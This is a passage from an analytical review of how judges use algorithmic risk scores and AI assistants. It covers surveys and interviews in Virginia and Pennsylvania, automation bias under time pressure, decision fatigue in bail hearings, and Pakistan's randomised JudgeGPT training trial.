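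Random sampling guards against bias in which judges were invited, but 390 of them did not reply. The share of the full sample that had ever used AI at work could therefore be anywhere from 14%, if no non-respondent had, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with no interest in AI may well have ignored a survey about it. Also, 31 of the replies came from bankruptcy judges, who do not set bail or sentence anyone.

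Like the experiment, the survey linked familiarity outside the courtroom to use inside it. Judges who used AI in their personal lives were more likely to use it in their work. Most judges had tried AI, but judges overall were almost evenly divided between optimism and concern about its effect on the judiciary.

Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported in 2026 that every judge in a study by the National Center for State Courts was using generative AI. The centre had picked judges known as early adopters, so the result does not show how common such use is among judges generally.

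British researchers who interviewed senior judges also thought that familiarity shaped the judges' attitudes to AI, the Law Gazette reported. They proposed an experiment to compare judges who have access to the technology with judges who work conventionally, measuring speed, reversal rates and litigants' satisfaction.

None of these surveys measures familiarity with risk assessments, which judges may not think of as AI. Interviews conducted before a survey of police and legal professionals suggested that most people in the field did not recognise the tools they often used as algorithms or AI. A judge who regularly reads risk scores may therefore truthfully report never having used AI.

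### What people say about algorithms and what they do with them

The researchers who ran those interviews later compared people's stated opinions of algorithms with their use of them. In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in late 2022 with 1,019 Americans who had worked in policing or law. Only 2.8% of them, about 29 people, had been judges, so the results are evidence about related professions rather than judges. The researchers also left judges out when comparing professions.

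In each experiment, participants received the same advice but the researchers randomly varied its source.

| Task | Human sources of advice | How participants treated the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a defendant will commit another felony within two years | A survey of 286 people, or an experienced judge | Gave it more weight than the survey, and at least as much as the judge |
| Decide whether to issue a search warrant | An anonymous informant, or an eyewitness | Relied on it more than the informant, and as much as the eyewitness |
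| Choose a prison sentence | A probation officer, a prosecutor or an experienced judge | Relied on it as much as the judge, and less than the probation officer |

The first experiment is the closest to a bail decision. Participants read eight short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated each one's risk. They then saw the advice and could change their estimate. In 79% of cases they moved less than halfway toward the advice, whatever its source. They gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the experienced judge's, a statistically significant difference.

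That difference is less reliable than it looks, because the study's formula for the weight of advice ignores direction. Someone who starts at 50%, sees advice of 60% and drops to 45% gets a weight of 0.5, despite moving away from the advice. The study also measured the distance between the final estimate and the advice, which avoids this flaw. On that measure, the algorithm's lead over the judge was about one point and not significant. The professionals did not show algorithm aversion, but the evidence that they preferred the algorithm is weak.

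Their comments were more sceptical. When asked at the end about the growing use of algorithms in sentencing and bail, participants wrote more negative remarks than positive ones. Some comments contradicted how participants had used the advice. One participant wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" after changing an estimate to match the algorithm's exactly. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" after giving the algorithm's advice no weight.

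The researchers chose these examples to make their point, and a few mismatches don't prove that opinions and behaviour are unrelated. But the researchers also cite earlier research on other computer systems, which found surprisingly little correlation between people's ratings of their trust in a system and their use of it.

The gap may arise because participants who are asked about algorithms in the courts give an opinion on policy, such as whether defendants deserve a human decision. When they judge a particular case, they have to produce a number, and with only a few lines of information they have little reason to ignore a second estimate. Anchoring may also contribute.

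Judges have more information than these participants had and are accountable for their decisions, so the experiments can't show how much weight working judges give to a risk score. But they suggest that a judge who criticizes algorithms may still be influenced by one.

### Virginia's judges and their risk scores

In Virginia, researchers have both surveyed judges and analysed their sentences. For *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) sent a survey in the winter of 2017–18 to all 161 judges of the state's circuit courts, which try felonies. They received 85 replies, a response rate of 53%, which is high for a survey of judges.

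Many Virginia judges knew little about the state's risk scores for nonviolent offenders, even after about fifteen years of statewide use. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the "black box"*, reports that only 29% of judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. The state's training on the tool consisted of two slides in a presentation for newly appointed judges.

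Eight in ten judges agreed with the idea behind the tool, that sentences for drug and property offenders should take into account the risk of reoffending. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and about a third said they usually did. When judging an offender's risk, roughly half relied equally on the tool and on their own experience, and a third relied mainly on experience.

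A minority of judges rejected the tool outright. One reported paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." In *Risk and Resources*, Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019) interviewed judges in the state and found a similar range. Some knew and welcomed the tool's benefits, while others did not know what it was for.

The judges' sentences varied far more than their stated support for the tool would suggest. In the 2016 fiscal year, the tool recommended alternatives such as probation, treatment or a short stay in jail for 3,396 low-risk offenders, and judges followed the recommendation in 42% of cases. One judge gave an alternative to 7% of low-risk offenders, and another to 85%.

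The survey was anonymous, so nobody could match a judge's answers to that judge's sentences. It therefore can't confirm that the judge at 85% trusted the tool and the judge at 7% did not. Chance also explains some of the variation between judges, especially those with few eligible cases.

Another explanation from Garrett and Monahan is that some judges had nowhere to send people. Seven in ten judges rated the treatment programmes and other alternatives in their area as less than adequate, and three-quarters said better provision would change their sentencing. One described a thirteen-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service. The sentencing data support this explanation, since districts with more treatment for addiction and mental illness also gave more sentences without jail.

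A judge who trusts the tool but has no treatment programme nearby will reject many of its recommendations, and in the records will look like a judge who distrusts it. Comparing judges within the same circuit, who share local services, would help to separate the two explanations. Rates for low-risk offenders ranged from 22% to 67% across the thirty-one circuits, so location probably accounts for a good part of the variation between judges.

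The survey also asked about a rule that would require judges to give a written reason for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative sentence. Six in ten judges thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences, but only a third favoured it.

### Intuition and deliberation

Judges may also differ in how they think. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) borrows a theory from Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who ran the 25 experiments on judges' ideology. The theory holds that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Judges generally decide by intuition, but sometimes check their intuition by reasoning it through. The "override" in the model's name refers to deliberation overruling a hunch, not to a judge rejecting a tool's recommendation.

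The theory fits the idea that shortcuts become habits with long practice. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk assessment could interrupt these habits by giving the judge a reason to question a first impression.

The study used the model to interpret interviews with judges in three cities that had adopted the Public Safety Assessment early, but did not test the model. All the judges saw some value in the tool, but those who liked it most tended to recommend it for younger and less experienced colleagues. They said that in their own cases it mostly confirmed what they had already decided. These judges trusted the tool but barely responded to it. If they decided first and then looked for confirmation, the score was unlikely to correct a mistaken hunch.

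The judges did not always understand the tool they trusted. One judge estimated that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together about 80%. The Dane County trial of the same tool found no such improvement.

Familiarity with one tool can also make the next one harder to accept. Some of the courts had previously used a different risk assessment, and judges there had learned to associate certain facts with danger. When the Public Safety Assessment left those facts out, the change felt wrong to them and seemed to contradict years of practice.

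Interviews like these can't show whether reflective judges respond to advice differently from intuitive ones, and the theory gives no clear prediction. A reflective judge is more likely to notice that a score conflicts with a hunch and to reconsider, but is also more likely to notice a good reason why the score is wrong. To find out, researchers would need to measure each judge's thinking style separately and compare decisions made with and without advice.

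### A tool that almost no judge used

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that it can be a mistake to look for the cause in the individual judge, as all these explanations do. She interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which the state's courts began using in July 2020. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case where it had changed what they did.

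The tool gives each offender a score from 0 to 18, but the judge never sees the score. For offenders at low or high risk, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information". This is a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report, in which probation officers describe the offender's background. For everyone else, the form shows "NA".

Pruss traces the neglect to three causes outside the judges' control. Counties already had their own customs about pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered them for every trial case, others only for serious cases or almost never, and none wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant.

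The second cause was a series of changes to the tool. From 2017 to 2019 the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, and many critics warned of racial bias. In response, the commission removed the most controversial features, including the display of the risk score. Critics saw the revised tool as less dangerous, but it also gave judges less information. Some judges told Pruss they would have preferred a plain label of high, moderate or low.

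The third factor was poor delivery. The pandemic disrupted the commission's information campaign, and several judges did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared. One could not believe that the county was using such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview with Pruss. Another was attending an online training session while being interviewed.

Her best evidence against distrust as the explanation comes from the judges who favoured risk assessment. Four of them actively supported other risk tools, but only one of the four regularly looked at this one. A self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the Ohio tool that the county's probation officers already used, which was "shinier and faster".

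Many judges had doubts about risk assessment. About half worried that it ignored the defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias. Seven said that their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Nine remarked, unprompted, that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, though none of them thought this applied to themselves. But these doubts usually came up only later in the conversation, and most judges wanted more data when passing sentence.

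Pruss makes a strong case that distrust does not explain how judges responded to this tool, because supporters and sceptics of risk assessment behaved alike. The case is weaker against explanations from attitudes in general. When nearly all judges ignore a tool, there is little difference between them for attitudes to explain. The most common reason the judges gave, that the tool was not useful, was also an attitude, and many were unfamiliar with the tool. The interviews add an account of where those attitudes came from. A questionnaire alone would have recorded low usefulness and low familiarity, and a reader could easily have blamed the judges for problems that the commission and the counties had created.

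The interviews have limits. Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% agreed to talk. She discloses that she campaigns against this kind of technology, and she regards her findings as an argument for abolishing risk assessments. She also relies on the judges' own account of their motives. Kennedy and colleagues found that people who express distrust often use an algorithm's advice, so people who deny distrust may still be discounting it. However, the commission's figures also support the finding that judges ignored the tool, because the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced.

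Virginia's tool advises judges on something they care about, the type of sentence to impose, and most judges say they read the worksheet it appears on. Judges there differ enormously in how often they follow the recommendation. Trust and familiarity could explain some of that difference, once researchers account for local treatment services. In Pennsylvania, the state would have needed to make its advice easier to find and more useful to judges before trust or familiarity could matter.

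## Workload and time pressure

Bail hearings often last less than five minutes, so even a judge who trusts a tool may have no time to check its advice. A heavy workload could lead the judge to accept the advice unchecked or not to read it at all.

### Two ways to save time

Checking a risk score means going back to the file to see whether the criminal record is right and whether the tool has missed something important. The time this takes depends on how often the advice is wrong and how easily the judge can spot the mistake:

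minutes per error found = minutes per check / (share of advice that is wrong × share of errors a check reveals)

Suppose a judge believes that 1 recommendation in 10 is wrong, and that spending five minutes on each file would reveal half of the errors. The judge would then expect to spend 5 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 100 minutes, for each error found. There may be time for that with 10 cases to hear but not with 60. Checking can still be worthwhile on a busy day if the case is serious enough, because a mistake would do more harm.

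Judges are more likely to accept advice without checking it when it is the quickest thing to read, suggests a ready-made decision and has usually been reliable. They are also more likely to do so when rejecting the advice takes work, as in Kentucky, where judges had to give a reason. They are more likely to skip advice that is hard to find or interpret, or that creates work if they follow it. For example, the advice from Pennsylvania's sentencing tool was easy to miss on the form, and following it meant ordering a report.

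A hurried judge can use shortcuts other than algorithmic advice, such as a personal rule of thumb or the prosecutor's request. Advice saves time only if it replaces some of the judge's work, and judges in the Pakistani trial who received an AI assistant reported no change in their workload.

### Evidence from medicine and automation

Research on workload and automation bias comes mainly from aviation and medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2011) reviewed 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and named workload, task complexity and time pressure as conditions that could make people rely too much on automated advice. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explained that this happens because people monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

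Later work shifted the emphasis from the number of tasks to the difficulty of checking. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, described in Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), found that people over-rely on automation even when they have only one task. The harder the output is to verify, the more likely they are to accept it. A judge with few cases might therefore still accept a score that is wrong because it omits a conviction held in another state's records.

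In an experiment on electronic prescribing by Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi, participants spent less of their time looking at safety information when they had computer support. When the support was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 newer experiments, several of which directly tested time or mental load. In one, people with less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion moved closer to it, while people with more time to study the problem beforehand relied more on their own judgement. Participants resisted the suggestions more on tasks that required logical reasoning, even when short of time. In another experiment, a high workload increased trust in a warning system that was right only 70% of the time, especially among people in a high-risk condition, but these participants still monitored the system effectively.

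The most detailed recent test on professionals is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had limited time for half of the images in each round.

The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. In about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did to unaided estimates, so relying on it more in a hurry was partly sensible. A hurried judge would gain less from a pretrial tool that predicts poorly.

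An increase of 0.06 is small, and results from other experiments conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which time pressure increased dependence on automation and a 2022 study in which time pressure reduced it. They suggest that the effect depends on the task. None of these experiments involved judges, who can follow a score without checking it or decide without looking at it.

### Scores in busy courtrooms

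The best account of how busy judges use risk scores is Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024). Between July 2022 and July 2023, he interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, 44% of the judges who heard pretrial cases there. He also spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of the courts, in the Midwest. The courts used different risk assessments. Court staff most often said a hearing lasted five minutes.

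Many judges described having too little time and information. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Smith, received the reports only as each case was called. In three of the courts, judges said that a shortage of public defenders left some defendants without a lawyer, so nobody presented facts in their favour.

Under these conditions, judges used scores that they did not fully trust. Judge Brown normally looked for the reasons behind a high score to see whether he agreed with it. When he was in a hurry and had not prepared, he turned straight to the score and used it to guess whether the prosecutor would ask for detention. Judge Williams doubted the accuracy of the interview answers behind her county's scores, but still found very high or very low scores useful. She found scores in the middle of little use.

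Judge Brown's account fits the idea that judges under time pressure accept scores without checking them. However, judges may also agree with scores more often in minor cases because the decisions are easy. Judge Miller advised following the tool for defendants whom the judge would release on a promise to return anyway. A high rate of agreement in quick, low-stakes cases is therefore poor evidence that judges are responding to the scores.

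Judges were more willing to set the score aside in serious cases, and most thought this acceptable when the score did not match their view of the charge. Judge Garcia was especially concerned about extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual, and her court's tool did not consider them. Esthappan watched her decide six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine, and his lawyer pointed to his low risk score. Garcia interrupted to order detention and said that the charge outweighed the score.

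Judges also overrode scores to be more lenient. Judge Garcia rejected a recommendation for strict conditions for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack cocaine, because the high score came from a long criminal history. But the charge often determined when judges used their discretion, and the New York research on bail found that judges gave the current charge too much weight. Extra attention to serious cases may therefore lead to more overrides without making them more accurate.

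Esthappan's study can't establish how much workload matters, because he interviewed judges about what they do and did not measure how scores affected their decisions. Judges' statements in court are also a poor guide to how they use scores. Most of the hearings he observed began with the judge announcing that a validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions, whatever the judge went on to decide. Still, the interviews suggest that the same judge may rely on a score in one case and dismiss it in another.

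### Responsiveness as a product of the caseload

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that responsiveness is not a fixed trait of a judge. Earlier studies usually assume that each judge has a constant tendency to follow advice. Raji and Liu let the tendency change with the cases the judge has already heard. Their model starts with J, the probability that a judge will switch to the tool's recommendation when it conflicts with the judge's own choice. It then describes three possible influences:

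| Influence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Exposure to advice | J = b + a × share of earlier cases with advice |
| Limited capacity | J = b − a × share of earlier cases with a high-risk prediction |
| Loss of trust | J = b − a × share of earlier cases in which the judge saw the tool make an error |

Here b is the judge's starting tendency and a is the strength of the influence. Exposure might matter because people like to be consistent, so a judge who rarely sees a score may stick to a routine that ignores it. Capacity might matter because a judge can respond to only a limited number of warnings. The trust formula is hard to apply to bail because nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

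An invented example shows how exposure to advice would affect a comparison between judges. Judges S and T are identical, with b = 0.2 and a = 0.4, and each hears 400 cases. Staff calculate scores only during the day, so S, who mostly works nights, sees advice in a quarter of cases, while T sees it in all cases. Without advice, each would disagree with the tool in 30% of cases.

| | Judge S | Judge T |
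|---|---|---|
| Cases with advice | 100 | 400 |
| Probability of switching (J) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Conflicts with the advice | 30 | 120 |
| Conflicts in which the judge switches | 9 | 72 |
| Overrides | 21 | 48 |
| Override rate in cases with advice | 21% | 12% |

If the two judges exchanged shifts, their override rates would eventually switch too, but a researcher would probably conclude that S distrusts the tool or is more independent.

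Capacity could create a similar false difference between judges. Suppose two identical judges both see advice in every case, with b = 0.6 and a = 0.5, but the tool rates 10% of the first judge's defendants as high-risk and 40% of the second's. The first judge would switch with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.40, so the second would look more resistant to advice only because of a more difficult caseload.

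The same problem affects trials. If S and T both saw advice in a random half of their cases, each would have a J of 0.4, and advice would change 12% of decisions. If one judge saw advice in every case and the other saw none, the first would have a J of 0.6, and advice would change 18%. A trial that shows each judge advice in half of their cases would therefore underestimate the effect of using the tool in every case. Under the capacity model, however, it would overestimate the effect, because the judge would see fewer warnings during the trial than afterwards.

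The Dane County trial provided printouts in some cases and not others. Its researchers tested for carry-over between cases and found none. Raji and Liu argue that the test could not detect an effect of the share of cases with printouts, because it reshuffled which cases had them while keeping that share the same.

Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate several judges whose responsiveness followed their formulas. Changing how the advice was divided among the judges altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but barely altered it for white men. The design of a trial could therefore matter a great deal if judges behave as the model assumes, which the simulation did not test. The temporary hotline screeners in Allegheny County fit the exposure model, since they saw few scores and followed them fairly loosely. The model does not explain why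 the influence of Virginia's scores faded over time while judges continued to receive them.

### Time of day and the missing study

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the effect of the decision environment on judges' responses to AI advice as one of the substantial gaps in the research. No published study appears to isolate the effect of workload on how often judges override an algorithm. The closest evidence concerns the time of day and prosecutors' requests.

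Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, analysed 96,318 bail hearings before 41 judges in a large American city between 2010 and 2015. Judges worked eight-hour shifts with one meal break, and defendants usually appeared in order of arrest. The release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points in the first two hours of the day shift, mostly because the mix of cases changed. After adjustment for this, the rate fell by about 6 points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by about 6 points between 6 p.m. and 9.15 p.m. It stayed flat after each meal, and the break itself made no significant difference.

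They also checked how often judges agreed with the prosecutor in 39,157 of the cases. If tired judges relied more on other people's recommendations, agreement should have risen during a session and fallen after a meal, but it did neither. A smaller study they cite, of 284 cases in New Jersey, also found no link between fatigue and departures from prosecutors' recommendations.

This is evidence against a strong effect of fatigue, but only weak evidence about how judges respond to algorithms. Judges know that a prosecutor represents one side, but they may treat a risk score as neutral. Time of day is also a rough measure of workload. Shroff and Vamvourellis had only a sample of the hearings, so they could not count how many cases a judge had already heard.

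A better study would take place in a court where judges rotate through shifts. The court would show the tool's advice in a random half of cases on every shift, keeping the share of cases with advice the same on busy and quiet days. It would also assign a second judge to some shifts at random, roughly halving each judge's caseload. The invented results below show how often judges' decisions might match the tool's recommendation.

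| | Without advice | With advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light shifts | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Heavy shifts | 66% | 78% | 12 points |

Advice had twice the effect on heavy shifts as on light ones when cases with advice are compared with cases without it. Looking only at cases with advice makes workload seem unimportant, because agreement in those cases is just 2 points higher on heavy shifts.

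*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an experiment in which participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a problem the automation had missed when their own workload rose by one unit. Differences in average workload between participants were not predictive. Researchers should therefore compare each judge's heavy shifts with that judge's light ones.

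To tell whether judges accept algorithmic scores unchecked or rely on them sensibly, a court would need to record how long judges spend on each file and identify scores that staff miscalculated. If heavy workloads cause automation bias, judges on heavy shifts should spend less time on each file and follow more of the incorrect scores. If heavy workloads lead judges to skip the advice instead, both correct and incorrect scores should influence their decisions less.

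Such a study would need about 7,000 cases to reliably detect the 6-point difference between heavy and light shifts in the example, and probably more, because all the cases in a shift share the same workload. With the 1,891 cases in the main Dane County analysis, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more.

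## Training judges to use the tool

Courts can train judges, but they can't change their politics or give them more years of experience. Researchers can also assign training at random, which makes its effect easier to test than the effects of most other characteristics. The only large test so far took place in Pakistan and concerned an AI assistant for research and writing, not a risk score.

### The assistant and the course

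Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million cases pending in 2024. Mehmood and colleagues built JudgeGPT for these courts with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are several generations behind those of late 2026. It draws on 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, split into passages of several hundred words. When a judge types a question, a keyword search picks the ten best-matching passages and adds them to the question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the passages.

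The search reduces but doesn't remove the risk of hallucination, in which a model generates plausible but false information, such as a precedent that doesn't exist. Pakistan's Supreme Court has cautioned judges to verify the references themselves.

The researchers enrolled 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Only about a quarter of them were familiar with large language models beforehand.

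| | Specific course | General course | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Access to JudgeGPT | Yes | Yes | No |
| Course | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | Technology and law | Technology and law |
| Dates of the course | Three waves: spring 2024, autumn 2024, spring 2025 | Spring 2025 | Spring 2025 |

The specific course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised using JudgeGPT for legal research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. They also learned that open legal questions, which are not tied to a particular law or precedent, are especially likely to produce hallucinations.

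The general course was equally long and covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not JudgeGPT. The control group took it too, so merely attending lectures could not explain a difference between the groups. All judges could earn a certificate, and the top 1% could win a trip to a symposium in Zurich. More than 95% handed in at least one assignment.

### How much the judges used it

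Judges who took the specific course logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts than the control group. Judges who had the same assistant but took the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts. These averages include judges who never logged in.

The totals exaggerate the difference, because the first wave had access almost a year before the general group. Forty weeks after getting access, judges from the specific course had logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, while judges from the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Some of the use was homework, since the specific course set assignments that required AI. About half of the first wave's prompts in the first six months came in March and April 2024, when the course was running.

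Use of JudgeGPT then fell, from 376 of 499 accounts active in March 2024 to 206 of 507 in August. By May 2026, after all the waves, only 234 of 1,531 accounts were active. Judges may have switched to other chatbots rather than stopped using AI. In the control group, which had no access to JudgeGPT, 55% of judges said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week.

### Two lotteries

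The survey results are less clear than the login counts. About three months after their course, judges who took the specific course were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to report using AI weekly. For judges who took the general course and had access, the difference was 6 points and not statistically significant. Support for using AI assistants in judicial work rose by about 0.22 on a four-point scale in both course groups, so the specific course did not raise support beyond the effect of access.

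Two lotteries assigned the judges to groups, which further complicates the comparison. The researchers described them in separate filings with the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments. According to *Update Document April 2024 Re-randomization* (2024), the first lottery, in February 2024, divided 980 judges between an early and a late place on the specific course. Interest in JudgeGPT then grew and more judges signed up. A later filing describes a second lottery in October 2024, which divided 580 new judges among the specific course, the general course and the control group.

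So only 218 of the 1,197 judges on the specific course were in the same lottery as the control group. The others had signed up earlier, perhaps because they were keener on AI. The study's appendix compares each wave separately with the control group.

| Course | Weekly use of AI (percentage points) | Support for AI (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, spring 2024 | +21 (5) | +0.31 (0.07) |
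| Specific, autumn 2024 | +7 (6) | +0.22 (0.08) |
| Specific, spring 2025 | +8 (7) | +0.16 (0.09) |
| General with access, spring 2025 | +7 (8) | +0.22 (0.10) |

Among judges from the second lottery, shown in the last two rows, the specific course did no better than the general one on either measure. Mehmood and colleagues describe the estimates for the waves as broadly similar, and the standard errors are too large to rule out that they are. But the effect on weekly use comes mostly from the first wave.

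The trial was also too small to show that access without specific training fails to raise use. The researchers calculate that it could reliably detect an effect of access on weekly use only if that effect was at least about 17 points, more than the 13 points they found for the specific course. The evidence that specific training raises use therefore comes mainly from the login and prompt counts, where the gap is so large that keenness alone is unlikely to explain it.

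### What the judges asked for

The researchers used a language model to classify the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. Open legal questions were the most common type, at about 40% of the average judge's conversations. Improving the judge's own text made up 17%, writing new text 15%, and finding legal sources 12%.

The specific course changed this mix. Judges who took it asked for more help improving text and summarising documents, and asked fewer open legal questions, as the course had recommended. They were also more likely to make the decision themselves and ask the assistant only to carry it out, for example by drafting the order.

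In about a fifth of requests, the judge supplied the facts and left the assistant to choose the outcome, produce the reasoning or write the opinion. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked how the case should end. Requests for a decision like this made up about 8% of the average judge's conversations, and they are the part of the trial closest to algorithmic advice on a verdict.

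Judges from the specific course may have delegated as many decisions or more, even with a better mix of tasks, because they sent so many more prompts. If a fifth of prompts delegated substantive work in both groups, a judge from the general course would have sent about 5 such prompts and a judge from the specific course about 42. The trial did not record whether judges accepted the answers, so it can't show how far the assistant influenced their rulings.

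### Cases closed and appeals

The researchers knew from court records how many cases each district closed, but not how many each judge closed. They calculated the share of each district's judges who had taken the first course, in spring 2024, and tested whether districts with a higher share closed more cases that year than before.

Training every judge in a district would add an estimated 9,239 closed cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges had taken the course, which implies 1,848 extra cases (0.2 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average district's total. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

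These figures imply that each trained judge closed about a third more cases, which is a lot for an assistant that active users prompted about once a day. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the lottery decided which volunteers trained first but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many volunteers could differ from others in ways that affect how fast they close cases. The researchers controlled for the number of judges and vacancies, and found no significant differences between districts before the trial.

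Pakistani courts also closed unusually many cases in 2024: 5.0 million, up from 3.3 million in 2023. If this surge was stronger in districts with many volunteers, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include part of it. The estimate is about 15 times its standard error in the main analysis, but only about twice its standard error in an alternative version that uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges.

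The case records also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of access, because the general group received JudgeGPT in 2025, after the records end. Judges with access might have closed as many extra cases without the specific course. The evidence on appeals covers only appeals to other judges in the same court, and reversals by higher courts will take years to appear.

The researchers looked for harm to the quality of written opinions and found none. A language model compared opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It rated the later one better in 59% of comparisons for the specific course and 42% for the control group, but a more cautious test found no significant difference. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The sample is weaker because the opinions came from coursework,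 so judges could choose which ones to submit. The plan in the AEA RCT Registry was for the academy to obtain a random sample of judgments.

### Which judges changed most

The study's main text breaks the results down only by province. The specific course raised logins in every province, by 67 in Punjab and by more in the others. The appendix adds three other comparisons.

After the specific course, judges below the median age of 43 logged in 89 more times than the control group, and older judges logged in 71 more times. The gap between the two age groups is a little over twice its standard error. Younger judges' support for AI also rose more, but that difference could be due to chance. Criminal and civil judges each logged in about 83 more times than the control group.

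The trial's comparison of judges by earlier familiarity with AI is unusable because no control judges were recorded as familiar. About a quarter of all the judges in the trial were, so this is very unlikely to be chance. Most likely the researchers recorded the control group's answers differently.

Mehmood and colleagues report no breakdown by experience, workload or earlier attitudes, although their first survey asked about all three. Age tracks experience more closely in Pakistan than in the United States, because Pakistani judges usually join by competitive examination and rise by promotion. The results by age are therefore weak evidence that less experienced judges take up a new tool more readily, but they don't show that these judges defer to it more.

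### Training and risk scores

JudgeGPT answers questions and drafts text, whereas a risk assessment gives the judge an unrequested opinion about a defendant. A course that gets judges to log in to JudgeGPT more often may not change how much weight they give a risk score that is already in the file.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether training changes how much weight judges give the tool's advice. The randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment varied whether judges saw the score, but not whether they had been trained to interpret it. These include the Dane County trial and a similar one in Utah, which supplied the data for *Triage Score* (2026). The Utah judges made the first decision about release on an online system, from written files alone, while also deciding whether there was probable cause for the arrest.

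Utah would be a good place to test training. The researchers obtained the documents that the judges had read, including the police statements, and the judges had no private information from a defendant's manner in the courtroom. The researchers could therefore see whether trained judges overrode the score more often when the file contained a good reason to.

Training on risk scores exists, although Garrett and Monahan described an "almost complete lack of judicial training" on the subject in Virginia. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's session *The Pretrial Services Report* covers how risk scores, interviews and criminal history should inform release decisions. Another session, *The PSA: An Ongoing Discussion on Predictive Validity*, explains how counties check the Public Safety Assessment against their own records. Participants have praised it, but judges can like a course without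 changing how they decide cases.

Kentucky illustrates why refresher courses might matter. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the effects of the state's 2011 bail law using more than a million criminal cases. Release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of the increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Nobody seems to have tested whether a refresher course would have prevented this.

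Refresher training that restored the law's early effect would not necessarily have been an improvement, because Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. Whether the extra releases were justified depends on how much harm detention does, which judges can't learn from a course on reading risk scores.

### More use or better judgement

Training can make judges follow a tool more often, or make them better at telling when to follow it. Discussions of risk assessment often focus on the first aim. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (2024), for example, argues that the tools have done little to reduce detention because judges frequently ignore the recommendations. Following the tools more often would help only if the recommendations that judges ignore are better than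 the decisions they make instead.

Training can aim to make judges follow a tool more often or to help them recognise when it is right. Suppose a judge and a tool disagree in 100 cases, and the tool is right in 60 of them and the judge in 40. Before training, the judge follows the tool in 30 of these cases, chosen more or less at random. One course persuades the judge to follow it in 60, still at random. Another leaves the number at 30 but teaches the judge to recognise when the tool is right.

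| | Before training | After a course that raises use | After a course that improves judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives way to the tool | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Tool was right in these cases | 18 | 36 | 27 |
| Judge overrides the tool | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Judge was right in these cases | 28 | 16 | 37 |
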